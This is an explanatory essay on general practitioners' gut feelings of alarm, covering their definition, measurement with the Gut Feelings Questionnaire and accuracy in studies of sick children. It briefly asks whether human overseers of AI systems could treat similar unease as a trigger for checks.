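# Clinicians' gut feelings as a formal reason to investigate, and what they suggest for the oversight of AI

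## Serious illness in general practice and the feeling that something is wrong

A general practitioner (GP) is a family doctor, usually the first doctor a patient sees, who decides whether the patient needs a specialist. GPs sometimes feel uneasy about a patient before they can say why, which researchers call a sense of alarm. They can also have a sense of reassurance, when they feel secure about how the patient's problem will turn out even though the diagnosis may still be uncertain. The phrase "gut feeling" covers both. A sense of alarm can lead a GP to order a test, phone a colleague or send someone to hospital with very little to write in the referral letter. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on the conditions in which GPs work.

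Most GP patients will get better on their own. A consultation in England lasts 10 to 12 minutes on average, according to *Diagnosing Sepsis in Primary Care* (Elbaroumi, 2026). In that time the GP has to hear the story, examine the patient, read the record, make a decision and write it all up. Blood results often arrive hours later or the next day. The GP can treat the patient on the spot, ask a colleague for a second opinion, or refer the patient to a specialist or hospital, urgently if need be. Patients who go home should leave with advice on what to watch for and when to come back, known as safety-netting. Elbaroumi recommends giving this advice both aloud and on paper, including the symptoms that should bring the patient back (such as confusion or a rash that does not fade under pressure), a way to reach help and a time limit.

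### Rare illness, seen early

Serious illness is rare in general practice, even among patients whose symptoms could point to it. According to Groves's *Could changes to primary care help improve cancer survival?* (2015), an average British GP sees hundreds, if not thousands, of patients with possible cancer symptoms a year, and fewer than eight of them have cancer.

The counts are more precise for acutely ill children. Clark, Cannings-John and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing children who are acutely ill in general practice*, linked the records of 6,703 children under five, seen at 225 practices in England and Wales, to hospital data. Of these children, 104 (1.6%) went into hospital within two days of the consultation. Among those whose records were complete enough to analyse, 0.8% had a serious diagnosis or stayed at least one night. Freire, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Care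 Provision and Emergency Department Use Among Children and Youth*, found a lower rate in Ontario, where 0.2% of 2.6 million sick visits to primary care led to a hospital stay or death within three days. Both rates are small, but they are not directly comparable, because the Ontario patients were up to 17 years old and more than a quarter of their visits took place by phone or video.

The few patients who are seriously ill often do not look it yet. Meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection of the blood or the lining of the brain, can kill within a day or so and starts out much like flu. McMillan, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed diagnosis is associated with complications following invasive meningococcal disease*, reviewed the hospital records of 104 Australians aged 15 to 24 who had it. A third had seen a GP first. The most common symptoms were headache, vomiting or nausea, and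 fever, each in more than 70% of patients. The textbook combination of fever, stiff neck and altered mental state appeared in only 11 of the 104. Parents learn to look for a rash that does not fade under pressure, and 59% of the patients had one in the first twelve hours after they sought care. But a rash can come late. McMillan and colleagues cite a British study of adolescents in which two thirds developed a rash, on average 19 hours after the first symptom. A GP who sees such a patient six hours after the first symptom may find only a headache and a fever.

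In frail older patients with sepsis, the condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, fever may never appear, and beta-blockers (common heart and blood-pressure drugs) can prevent the racing pulse that would otherwise give warning. Elbaroumi notes that the first sign may be a fall, new confusion, or a relative's remark that the patient is not quite himself. A GP who has known the patient for years can notice such a change even when every measurement is in the normal range. This is probably the best reason to think that a doctor's unease could be informative, but without an abnormal measurement the doctor may struggle to justify that unease to anyone else.

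### A man sent home with enteritis

*A Reflective Verbalization Strategy to Trigger Alternative Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Isoda, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that a doctor recalled. A 30-year-old man came to a clinic with sudden fever, vomiting, abdominal pain, profuse diarrhoea and a fast pulse. The doctor diagnosed infectious enteritis, a gut infection that usually clears by itself, but felt during the examination that something was wrong. The doctor could not work out what the feeling meant, concluded that enteritis was still highly likely, treated the symptoms and sent the man home. He later lost consciousness and came back through the emergency room. He had toxic shock syndrome, a reaction to bacterial toxins that can quickly become fatal.

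Looking back, the doctor could trace the unease to a fast pulse, slightly quickened breathing and a faint reddening over the whole body. Each sign could be mistaken for an effect of fever and fluid loss. Isoda and colleagues attribute the error to confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits one's first idea) and anchoring (staying too close to that idea).

Isoda and colleagues also describe doctors who stopped to ask what was bothering them. In one case, a woman in her thirties had fever and neck pain after a traffic accident, and whiplash seemed the obvious explanation. Her doctor felt that the pain was too severe for whiplash and noticed that the fever had come first. She had an abscess deep in the neck, possibly from a decayed tooth. Isoda and colleagues recommend comparing the patient with the typical picture of the suspected disease, point by point, until the doctor can say what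 doesn't fit. They concede that there is little evidence so far that this improves diagnosis.

Isoda and colleagues do not say whether the doctor in the enteritis case was a GP, though most GPs would recognise the situation. The bigger problem is that somebody remembered the case because it went badly. Doctors rarely write up patients who made them uneasy but soon recovered at home, and finding out how often unease is right requires counting both kinds of case.

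### How many GPs say they use it

Elbaroumi's review states that up to 98% of GPs cite gut feeling as their principal method of diagnosing sepsis, but the survey behind that figure doesn't show how GPs rank their methods. In *Use of sepsis-related diagnostic criteria in primary care*, Mulders, Loots and colleagues (2021) invited 2,560 Dutch GPs to fill in an online questionnaire and received 206 usable replies, a response of about 8%. Of those 206 GPs, 98.1% reported using gut feeling to recognise sepsis. They could name more than one method, and three quarters also looked for ongoing deterioration, while 38% used a formal checklist.

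In an earlier Dutch survey, *Recognition of sepsis in primary care*, Loots, Arpots and colleagues (2017) asked 160 GPs to think of the last adult they had sent to hospital with an acute infection and to rate what had mattered in that decision. Gut feeling was rated important or very important by 92.1% of the GPs, general appearance by 94.1%, the patient's history by 92.0% and the physical examination by 89.3%. These GPs seem to give gut feeling about as much weight as the other evidence.

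GPs can disagree about the same patient, even though many of them use gut feeling. Mulders and colleagues also gave their respondents six fictitious patients. For one of them, 20 of 175 GPs thought sepsis unlikely, while 60 thought it likely or very likely. Most of a panel of ten hospital specialists did not class that case as sepsis. A written case is a poor test of gut feeling, because the GP cannot see the patient's face or compare the visit with an earlier one.

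### Counting right and false alarms

Suppose a GP sees 1,000 patients, 10 of them seriously ill, and feels alarm about 204 of the 1,000. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 6 | 198 | 204 |
| No alarm | 4 | 792 | 796 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all patients who are seriously ill, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill patients who cause alarm, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients who don't cause alarm, here 792 of 990, or 80%.

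Sensitivity and specificity start from patients whose condition is already known, but a GP has an alarm and doesn't yet know the patient's condition. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that turn out to be right, here 6 of 204, or about 3%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients without an alarm who turn out not to be seriously ill, here 792 of 796, or about 99.5%.

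The likelihood ratio connects the two views. It is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of illness, and one finds it by dividing the chance of an alarm in an ill patient by the chance of an alarm in a healthy one:

0.60 / 0.20 = 3

Before the alarm, the odds of serious illness are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. After it, they are 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3 in 102, the 3% found earlier. When the GP feels no alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. This halves the odds, lowering the chance of illness only from 1% to 0.5%.

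If the same doctor, with the same sensitivity and specificity, works where 10% of patients are seriously ill, then 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The doctor has a gut feeling that something is wrong with 60 of them, and with 180 of the 900 who are not seriously ill. The PPV is now 60 of 240, or 25%, although the doctor's gut feeling has not improved. Predictive values therefore do not carry over from a hospital to a GP's surgery, even when sensitivity and specificity do, which they often don't.

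A high NPV is especially easy to misread. A GP who never felt alarm about anyone would have an NPV of 99% in the first example, because 99% of the patients are fine. Clark and colleagues found this problem with a real scoring tool, the Liverpool quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which gives a child one point each for an abnormal heart rate, abnormal breathing rate, reduced consciousness and slow return of colour to pressed skin. Of 5,568 children with enough data, 867 scored at least one point, and 26 of those went into hospital within two days, as did 59 of the children who scored zero. The tool had a sensitivity of 30.6%, a specificity of 84.7%, a PPV of 3.0% and a likelihood ratio of about 2. Its NPV was 98.7%, but 98.5% of all the children stayed out of hospital anyway. Clark and colleagues attribute the high NPV to the low base rate, and warn that GPs who used such scores without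 thought could make more referrals than hospitals can sustain.

### Trigger and verdict

How useful an alarm with a 3% PPV is depends on its purpose. Suppose clinicians treated it as a verdict of serious illness, meaning a judgement that by itself settles what happens to the patient. In the invented example, it would be wrong 198 times out of 204. Treating the absence of an alarm as a verdict of health would be right far more often, but 4 of the 10 ill patients would be sent home because of it.

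A trigger is a signal that requires a set next step but settles nothing by itself. A 3% chance of serious illness may be enough for a trigger, depending on how burdensome the step is, how much it can find out and how bad it would be to miss the illness. Counting a patient's breaths and taking a blood pressure adds a few minutes to the consultation, and doing that for 204 people to catch 6 seems worthwhile. Sending all 204 to hospital is harder to justify, because unnecessary referrals bring anxiety, ambulance journeys and pressure on crowded emergency departments, as Elbaroumi notes. But when a GP suspects sepsis, laboratory results can come too late, and the GP may have to refer on clinical grounds alone. The referral is still a trigger, since the hospital doctors examine the patient and can send him home.

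The doctor who saw the man with apparent enteritis could not interpret the feeling of alarm and so let the diagnosis stand. Under a rule that made such alarm a reason to investigate, the doctor would have had to check the man's skin and breathing rate again, or observe him for an hour, even without interpreting the feeling. Nobody can know whether that would have been enough.

Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues, who first defined the concept, saw it in much the same way. For *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice* (2009), they asked 27 Dutch and Belgian GPs and former GPs to agree on a description of the alarm. The panel described it, roughly, as unease about a possible bad outcome without specific indications. The panel also agreed that the alarm starts the diagnostic process by prompting the GP to weigh explanations that might involve something serious, and that it fades as the diagnosis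 and the right treatment become clearer. Where possible, the panel added, the GP should take specific steps to prevent serious harm. Those steps may have to come before the diagnosis, so an alarm can call for precautions as well as more tests.

When is an alarm that nobody can yet explain a good enough reason to investigate? The answer depends on measurements of real GPs and on how burdensome the next step is. A second question concerns people who oversee AI systems, for instance by reading a system's outputs or approving its actions. They too may be looking for rare faults among many sound cases, and may feel that something is off before they can say what. Should they treat that unease as a trigger for a check, as GPs can, or may it stand as the final decision?

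## Defining the feeling and recording it

Researchers have to agree on what counts as an alarm before they can measure how often GPs' alarms are right. For *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (2009), Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues held four group discussions about gut feelings with 28 Dutch GPs from outside the universities. Teaching staff at three university departments had suggested doctors who might like to reflect on how they diagnose, so the groups probably leaned towards people already interested in the subject. The first three groups included too few inexperienced women, so the researchers added a fourth, made up of seven women who had worked as GPs for about four years on average.

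According to Stolper and colleagues, the moderator introduced the topic as the non-analytical side of diagnosis without using the phrase "gut feeling", and every group soon brought it up. But their printed script includes the phrase in its opening remarks, and the moderator was supposed to raise the distinction between alarm and reassurance if the GPs did not. The discussions are therefore good evidence that GPs recognise the two feelings, but weaker evidence that they would have divided them that way unprompted.

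Many of the GPs talked about whether a patient "fits", meaning whether the patient matched the picture they expected from what they knew about that patient or about a disease. One GP said that patients usually sing the same song, and that a change in the song alerts the doctor. The mismatch could be in how someone sat or spoke, and GPs often noticed it before they had begun to reason. Some felt it in the abdomen or as a faster heartbeat. The researchers drew three elements of alarm from these accounts: the doctor senses that something is wrong without having an objective argument for it, distrusts the situation because the outcome is uncertain, and feels a need to intervene.

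The feelings were more about what to do next than about any particular disease. A GP could feel reassured about sending one patient with chest pain home and just as reassured about sending another to hospital, because both decisions could seem clearly right.

One GP remembered a patient with a tight chest. Effort did not bring the tightness on, heart medication did not relieve it, and the patient seemed very well. The GP distrusted the situation anyway, and the patient was having a heart attack. The GP added that it would no longer matter if the next four referrals had nothing wrong with them. Finding one heart attack in five referrals would be a good result, but the GP was recalling a success, and the four failures were hypothetical. Other GPs in the groups regarded gut feelings as a pitfall and pointed out that nobody had evidence for their value.

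### Eleven statements and 27 experts

Stolper and colleagues turned these accounts into a definition using a Delphi procedure, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see how the group responded and rate them again. They phoned 30 doctors who taught or did research at universities and recruited a panel of 27. The panel began with six statements based on the group discussions and rated each from 1 (total disagreement) to 9 (total agreement). The researchers asked members to explain any rating below 7. A statement passed if at least 70% of the panel rated it 7 or higher.

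After each round, two of the researchers used the comments to reword or drop the statements that had fallen short. The panel learned about the earlier group discussions only in the fourth and last round, when members met in groups of five to seven to discuss the statements. Nine members could not attend and rated the statements by e-mail.

None of the six original statements passed the first round. The panel considered eleven statements in all and accepted seven. The table summarizes them and gives the share of the panel that rated each one 7 or higher.

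| Subject | First version | Accepted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the GP feels | Alarm and reassurance both reflect how certain the GP is about the outcome (37%) | Alarm is an uneasy feeling, out of concern about a possible bad outcome (100%) |
| Evidence | The GP worries without any objective argument (59%) | The GP worries without having found specific indications yet (100%) |
| Diagnosis | The feelings have very little to do with forming hypotheses (33%) | Alarm prompts the GP to weigh hypotheses that might involve a serious outcome (89%) |
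| Action | Some intervention seems necessary to prevent imminent serious problems (59%) | If possible, the GP needs to start specific management to prevent serious problems (89%) |
| Reassurance | The GP feels secure about the outcome without objective arguments (44%) | The GP feels secure about management and course, perhaps without a certain diagnosis (85%) |
| Change during the consultation | Added in the second round (31%) | Alarm and reassurance are a changing part of the diagnostic process (74%) |
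| How alarm ends | Added in the second round (50%) | Alarm decreases as the diagnosis and the right management become clearer (78%) |

The panel decided that a sense of alarm sets off diagnostic reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of the researchers' earlier suggestion that gut feelings were separate from it.

Agreement with the statement about action stayed at 58% or 59% for three rounds and rose to 89% only after the meetings. Discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the members may have given way to each other. Stolper and colleagues acknowledge that people in such procedures tend to move towards the group's opinion. The statement about change passed with 74% agreement, or 20 of 27 people, one more than it needed.

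### Missing indications, not missing words

Of the four rejected statements, two tried to describe reassurance, and one was the researchers' attempt to explain both feelings by the GP's degree of certainty. The fourth, statement 7, defined alarm as a feeling that the doctor cannot express in specific terms. Under this definition, the feeling arises from the patient's history or examination and helps the doctor make decisions that prevent a serious outcome. The researchers dropped the statement after 33% of the panel accepted it in one round and 42% in the next.

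The vote doesn't prove that the panel objected to the part about expression, because the statement made several claims at once. Stolper and colleagues attribute its failure to the difficulty of fitting every aspect of gut feelings into one definition. But the definition that passed requires that the doctor has not yet found specific indications, not that the doctor is unable to put the feeling into words.

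Suppose a man who never asks for home visits asks for one. His GP examines him and finds nothing, but remains uneasy because he never calls. Although she can explain her unease, it still counts as a sense of alarm, because his call is not a sign of any disease. If she then finds a fever and a stiff neck, she has specific indications, and her alarm becomes a suspicion of meningitis. A rule that accepted only feelings that doctors could not explain would penalise her for giving her reason.

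Some doctors can't explain their gut feelings. Oliva, March and colleagues (2016), in *Gut feelings in the diagnostic process of Spanish GPs*, quote a GP who said that, if asked why something about a patient did not add up, a doctor would not even dare to answer. Philosophers and psychologists call such knowledge tacit. Barais, Hauswaldt and colleagues (2017), in *COGITA network has constructed a glossary of diagnostic reasoning terms*, describe it as personal knowledge that is hard to pass on in speech or writing. The panel's definition covers both doctors who cannot explain and those who partly can. A form for recording alarms should therefore include an optional field for the reason.

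### Reassurance is not the reverse of alarm

On the panel's account, a GP who feels no alarm is not necessarily reassured, and reassurance does not mean that the patient is well. GPs feel alarm only when there is no diagnosis, whereas a clear diagnosis can reassure them even when it is bad news for the patient. For example, a GP who is sure that a patient has appendicitis and has already phoned the hospital may feel entirely secure.

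GPs also seem to notice reassurance much less than alarm. One member of the Dutch discussion groups guessed that doctors are unaware of it in 90 or 95 cases out of 100. A GP who reports no alarm may therefore feel reassured or have no particular feeling, and a record with only "alarm" and "no alarm" as options would not distinguish the two.

Another GP in the groups referred patients if either the medical facts pointed to illness or the gut feeling was bad, even when the other was reassuring. A gut feeling could therefore add a referral but never cancel one. This seems prudent as long as nobody knows how reliable feelings of alarm and reassurance are, though it means more referrals.

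### When finding nothing is a warning

Barais, Morio and colleagues (2014), in *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, studied how French GPs come to suspect a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The researchers put the three-month death rate at 18%. The symptoms are vague, and the GPs described pain on effort, pain on breathing in and pain that looked like a strained muscle.

The researchers interviewed 28 GPs. Fourteen had recently sent a patient to the emergency unit of the hospital in Brest, where doctors found an embolism. The other fourteen recalled a case of their own, sometimes from years before. The GPs' suspicion had four sources: the absence of signs pointing to any other disease, a sudden change in the patient, a feeling that something was seriously wrong, and the memory of having missed an embolism in the past. Eighteen of the 28 described the gut feeling.

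An examination without findings can make a GP more worried about a breathless patient, because pneumonia or heart failure usually leaves signs that a GP can find. A GP who works through the alternatives one by one and is left with an embolism suspects a named disease, but one who only senses that the findings do not explain the breathlessness has a sense of alarm. The GPs in the interviews did not always separate the two, and probably could not have.

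The difference does not always matter much for the patient. Four of the fourteen GPs in the Brest group had not suspected an embolism and had sent their patients to hospital for other reasons, such as pneumonia or coronary heart disease. Their patients did need hospital care, although the GPs had suspected the wrong disease.

A doctor who suspects a particular disease can order particular tests. For a possible embolism, doctors can use the Wells rule, a score that includes three points if the doctor thinks an embolism is more likely than any other explanation. Barais and colleagues suggest that a GP could express alarm through these points. A patient who scores more than 4 goes to hospital for imaging, while one who scores 4 or less has a blood test called D-dimer, which can help rule out a clot. The doctor's judgement alone therefore leads to a blood test, and the patient needs points from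 other findings to be sent for imaging. None of the 28 GPs used the rule. Most had never heard of it, and those who knew it thought it belonged in hospitals.

These interviews cannot show how often an unexplained complaint is caused by an embolism. Nearly all the GPs described patients who had turned out to have one, and the researchers did not recruit GPs who had missed a case.

### Impressions, empathy and nerves

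A GP may also confuse a sense of alarm with a clinical impression, an overall judgement of how ill the patient is that the doctor can explain from the history, observation and examination. A GP might judge from a child's temperature, colour and breathing that the illness is mild and still feel uneasy. Barais and colleagues cite research on children with serious infections in which gut feeling had a higher specificity than clinical impression, so the doctors' gut feelings and clinical impressions must sometimes have differed. That is a good reason to record both, though how useful the difference is depends on their accuracy.

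Empathy is harder to separate from alarm. Several members of the Delphi panel connected gut feelings with empathy for the patient. The researchers told them to set it aside, reasoning that empathy has no diagnostic value and becomes relevant once the doctor knows the diagnosis and has to plan treatment. Some members disagreed in their ratings, and later work gives them some support. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, a systematic review, links gut feelings about cancer with the GP's empathy. Some of the French GPs also took a patient's fear as a clue to an embolism, although one replied that all patients are anxious when something is wrong. A doctor who is quick to notice fear will have more such clues. Excluding empathy is best understood as a choice about what to study, because the panel had not settled the matter.

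The doctor's own anxiety is the hardest feeling to tell apart from a gut feeling. One French GP had seen a patient in bed with what looked like bad influenza and had not prescribed a blood thinner. Many years later the GP still felt guilty and said that embolism now always came to mind. Such a memory could make a doctor usefully alert or just nervous, and the two may feel the same to the doctor. The Dutch GPs also named sympathy, aversion and guilt as emotions that interfere with gut feelings, and one said that anger at a patient switched the gut feeling off completely.

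The agreed definition describes how the doctor feels and does not require the feeling to come from anything about the patient. Only statement 7, which was rejected, required this, by tying the alarm to the history or the examination. A GP who worries about every patient therefore always meets the definition, and one can distinguish that GP from a perceptive one only by following up what happened to their patients.

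### Do GPs elsewhere recognise it?

Dutch has a stock phrase, *niet pluis*, for the sense that something is amiss, so the concept might have been peculiar to Dutch. Le Reste, Coppens and colleagues (2013), in *The transculturality of 'gut feelings'*, gave 34 French GPs the same six opening statements. After three rounds, the GPs agreed on nine statements, most of them close to the Dutch ones, though they were more cautious than the Dutch about reassurance.

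In Majorca, Oliva and colleagues held three group discussions with 20 GPs, who recognised both feelings. The GPs often used the word *corazonada*, a hunch that comes from the heart, and spoke of a little light coming on. They were comfortable following their gut feelings but unsure how accurate those feelings were. As in the Netherlands, the moderators had prepared a prompt about the two types. One group had only four people because a fire at the health centre led the others to think the meeting was cancelled.

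German has no equivalent of *niet pluis*, and researchers in Germany coined the word *Alarmgefühl*. *The linguistic validation of the gut feelings questionnaire in three European languages* (Barais, Hauswaldt and colleagues, 2017) reports that GPs across Europe recognised a description of the sense of alarm even when their language had no phrase for it.

The concept seems to apply well across European countries, but Stolper co-authored the French, Spanish and German work as well as the Dutch, and all these teams started from the Dutch ideas. Their results also concern only the description of the feeling, and two GPs who recognise the same feeling can have it about different patients.

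### The Gut Feelings Questionnaire

Stolper, Van de Wiel and colleagues (2013) turned the accepted statements into a seven-item questionnaire in *Family physicians’ diagnostic gut feelings are measurable*. Later versions have ten items because they also cover the GP's plan and diagnosis. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022) used an eleven-item version that also has the closing question at the beginning. GPs answer items 2 to 6 on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

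| Item | What the GP reports | Use in the scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 11 | The gut feeling: something is wrong, everything fits, or not applicable | Either answer can establish alarm or reassurance |
| 2 | Confidence in the plan or the outcome | Reassurance if above 3, when item 1 or 11 is "not applicable" |
| 3 | Concern because something does not add up | Alarm if above 3, when item 1 or 11 is "not applicable" |
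| 4 | Intention to weigh explanations with serious outcomes | As item 3 |
| 5 | Uneasy feeling about possible bad outcomes | As item 3 |
| 6 | Need for specific management to prevent serious problems | As item 3 |
| 7 to 10 | Chosen action, need for an earlier follow-up or referral, likeliest diagnosis, confidence in the diagnosis | None |

Under this rule, a GP who answers "everything fits" at the start and "something is wrong" at the end meets the condition for both feelings, and Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues do not explain which one counts. A single agreement on items 3 to 6 can also produce an alarm, even when the GP knows exactly what is wrong. For example, a GP might answer "not applicable" because the patient plainly has heart failure, and then trigger an alarm by agreeing that the case needs specific management.

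No item on the questionnaire asks whether specific indications are missing, although the panel had agreed unanimously on that condition. This may be one reason why alarms are so common. In a study by Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues, 155 Spanish GPs filled in the form for 1,487 patients with a new complaint and recorded alarm for 324 (22%), reassurance for 1,120 (75%) and neither for 43. *Gut Feelings Questionnaire in daily practice* (Barais, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2018) found alarm in 23% to 31% of consultations in Belgium, France and the Netherlands. The Spanish GPs felt alarm about 27% of patients who had at least one symptom associated with cancer and 16% of the others. Those symptoms ranged from a cough to coughing up blood, and a GP who worries about a patient coughing up blood has a specific indication.

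### What the validation established

Stolper and colleagues could not check the questionnaire against an independent test of whether a doctor has a gut feeling, because none exists. They wrote sixteen short cases, nearly all from patients whom the GPs on their own team had seen, and labelled each with the feeling it was meant to prompt. In an initial study, 26 GPs filled in the questionnaire for the first fifteen cases. The researchers called a case clear if most of these GPs reported the expected feeling and ambiguous if they did not. Another 49 GPs, who did not know the study was about gut feelings, then judged ten cases each.

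The correlation between the label and the GPs' answer to the closing question was 0.72 in the clear cases and 0.16 in the ambiguous ones (1 would be a perfect match). Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely the answers to the different items move together, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62 between the two groups of GPs, which researchers usually call substantial.

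These figures show that Dutch GPs use the questionnaire consistently, but not that the feeling is right about the patient. The test was also somewhat circular, because the clear cases were mostly ones on which an earlier group of GPs had already agreed. The ambiguous cases may be more revealing. One was labelled as alarm, but only 4 of 30 readers felt alarmed and 18 felt reassured. Either the written version had lost whatever alarmed the original doctor, or another doctor seeing the same patient would not have been alarmed.

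The analysis also seems to contradict the panel on reassurance, because the answers fell along a single dimension, with alarm at one end and reassurance at the other. But only one item measured reassurance directly, against five for alarm, and a single item is unlikely to form its own dimension. The cases had also been chosen because one of the two feelings had played a role in them. A doctor who leans towards alarm about a written case will express less confidence, even if the two feelings have different causes.

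Barais and colleagues had translators put the English questionnaire into French, German and Polish and others translate it back, then asked GPs to check the result. None of the three languages had a ready equivalent for "uneasy feeling", which is central to the concept, and the French version means something closer to "I am bothered". Polish GPs could not refer a patient more quickly than usual, because a national body controls referrals. By 2022 the questionnaire existed in seven languages, according to Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues, and *The linguistic validation of the gut feelings questionnaire in Turkish* (2023) added another. Differences between countries in how often GPs report alarm could still be partly due to wording.

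### One question or eleven

A busy GP would rather answer yes, no or unsure to one question: do you feel that something is wrong with this patient? The validation study suggests that this would capture most of what the long form does. The form's closing question matched the labels of the clear cases better than any other item did. The other items' correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.67 in absolute value. The alpha of 0.91 also means that the items largely repeat one another.

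The long form still has advantages for research because it separates reassurance from the absence of alarm, which a plain "no" does not, and shows what the GP thought the diagnosis was. The single question, with an optional line for the reason, is probably better for a rule that GPs have to follow in every consultation.

Someone must then decide in advance whether an "unsure" answer counts as an alarm. In the validation study's published counts, 164 of the 215 answers (76%) for the seven clear cases labelled alarm were alarm, and another 33 were "impossible to say or not applicable". Counting those 33 as alarms would raise the share to 92%. For the four clear cases labelled reassurance, the same choice would raise the share of alarms from 10% to 17%. Whether to count unsure answers as alarms depends on how burdensome the next step is.

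### Before the results come back

The GP should record the feeling at the end of the consultation, before any test results or specialist's letters arrive. In the study by Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues, GPs completed the form right after seeing the patient, and the researchers searched the medical records for new diagnoses two and six months later.

One reason for this order is that knowing the outcome can distort memory. A GP who hears on Thursday that Monday's patient had a heart attack will easily remember having been worried, but will hardly remember worrying about Tuesday's patient, who was fine. Barais and colleagues name recall bias as a limitation of their interviews, especially for GPs recalling cases from months or years earlier.

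The definition gives another reason to record the feeling before test results arrive, since the alarm it describes fades as the diagnosis becomes clearer. A GP who fills in the form after an abnormal blood test is reporting a conclusion drawn from the result. If the test is normal, the GP may no longer feel alarmed and tick "everything fits", so a false alarm goes uncounted. Both errors make gut feelings look more accurate than they are.

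The GP's own actions can also distort the record. The seven-item version counted an intention to refer the patient sooner than usual as a sign of alarm. The scoring used in Spain leaves that item out, which is an improvement, because GPs refer patients for many reasons, including the patient's insistence. Inferring alarm from the referral letter afterwards has the same weakness.

Filling in the form may also change the feeling. A GP who has just answered a question about explanations with serious outcomes may become more worried. The form asks its main question both first and last, so such a change can be seen. But either answer is enough for an alarm, so worry caused by the form counts as much as worry the GP already had.

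## Measuring how often the alarm is right

Once a doctor has recorded an alarm, researchers have to find out what was wrong with the patient. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) did this for sick children in Flanders. Their *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* probably makes the best case so far for taking alarms seriously. In 2004 the researchers recruited children up to 16 who came to a GP or community paediatrician with an illness of no more than five days. The analysis covers 3,890 of them.

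At the end of each visit, before any test results arrived, the doctor recorded whether their clinical impression was of a serious illness and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. Doctors could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as an alarm.

A child counted as seriously ill if they spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a confirmed infection. A panel that did not know the doctors' answers decided which children qualified. Of the 21 who did, twelve had pneumonia, six had a kidney infection and three had other infections.

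### Alarm about children who seemed fine

The doctors' clinical impression was that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. Six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt alarm about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No alarm | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
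| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

The doctors felt alarm about 2 of the 6 ill children (33.33%) and about 44 of the 3,363 others (1.308%), which gives the likelihood ratio:

0.3333 / 0.01308 = 25.5

Before the alarm, the odds of serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Multiplying them by the alarm's likelihood ratio of 25.5 gives odds of about 1 to 22, so the PPV is about 4%. The alarm was very informative, but it was false in 44 of 46 cases because there were about 560 children without a serious infection for every child with one.

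Whether 44 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. They amount to about one for every 77 children who seemed fine, and examining 44 children a second time is not much extra work.

The likelihood ratio is based on two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. If one of the two had not alarmed the doctor, the ratio would have been about 12.7. Van den Bruel and colleagues write that acting on the alarms could have prevented two of the six cases from being missed, but judging by their other figures, two seems to be an upper limit. The doctors did not refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit. They had judged four of those nine seriously ill, so at most five of the six children in the table can have gone home, and at least one went to hospital straight away despite the doctor's reassuring impression.

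Among all 3,890 children, the doctors felt alarm about 13 of the 21 with a serious infection and 107 of the others. The alarm therefore had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 97% and a positive predictive value of 11%. But in 11 of those 13 cases the doctor had either already judged the child seriously ill or left the clinical impression blank, so the alarm seldom identified an ill child whom the examination had missed.

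The alarm was still more selective than the clinical impression. Of the 294 children doctors judged seriously ill, at most 15 had a serious infection, a positive predictive value of no more than 5%.

Doctors also did not always act on their alarm. They did not refer nine of the seriously ill children at the first visit, though four of the nine had alarmed them. One of the four was a drowsy five-year-old who would not laugh. The doctor suspected a stomach virus and a cold, but the child had a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

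### What alarmed the doctors

Van den Bruel and colleagues also examined which features were associated with an alarm when the clinical impression was reassuring. They report odds ratios, meaning the odds of an alarm when a feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent, with the other features held equal.

| Feature | Odds ratio for an alarm | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
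| Convulsions | 61.7 | 3.6 to 1,070 |
| Reduced consciousness | 52.0 | 2.7 to 992 |
| Parent says this illness is different | 36.3 | 12.3 to 107 |
| Fast breathing | 13.6 | 3.5 to 53 |
| Urinary symptoms | 13.5 | 3.7 to 49 |
| Weight loss | 10.5 | 1.5 to 73 |
| Child does not laugh | 3.8 | 1.5 to 10 |
| Cough | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.74 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.69 |

Van den Bruel and colleagues identify the parent's concern as the strongest influence apart from the child's own condition. The odds ratios for convulsions and reduced consciousness are higher, but so uncertain that they give little indication of how strong the associations are.

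Temperature made no difference, although the researchers had expected a high fever without an obvious source to alarm doctors. Cough and diarrhoea made an alarm less likely, perhaps because they gave doctors an explanation. Van den Bruel and colleagues think diarrhoea should worry doctors more than it does, since it can be an early symptom of sepsis. All the features together accounted for only about a third of the variation in alarms.

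The result for parental concern partly reflects the study's instructions. The researchers had told the doctors that a gut feeling might come from the parents' behaviour, such as a mother seeming more anxious than at earlier visits. The doctors also recorded the parents' concern themselves, and an alarmed doctor may be more likely to notice a worried parent.

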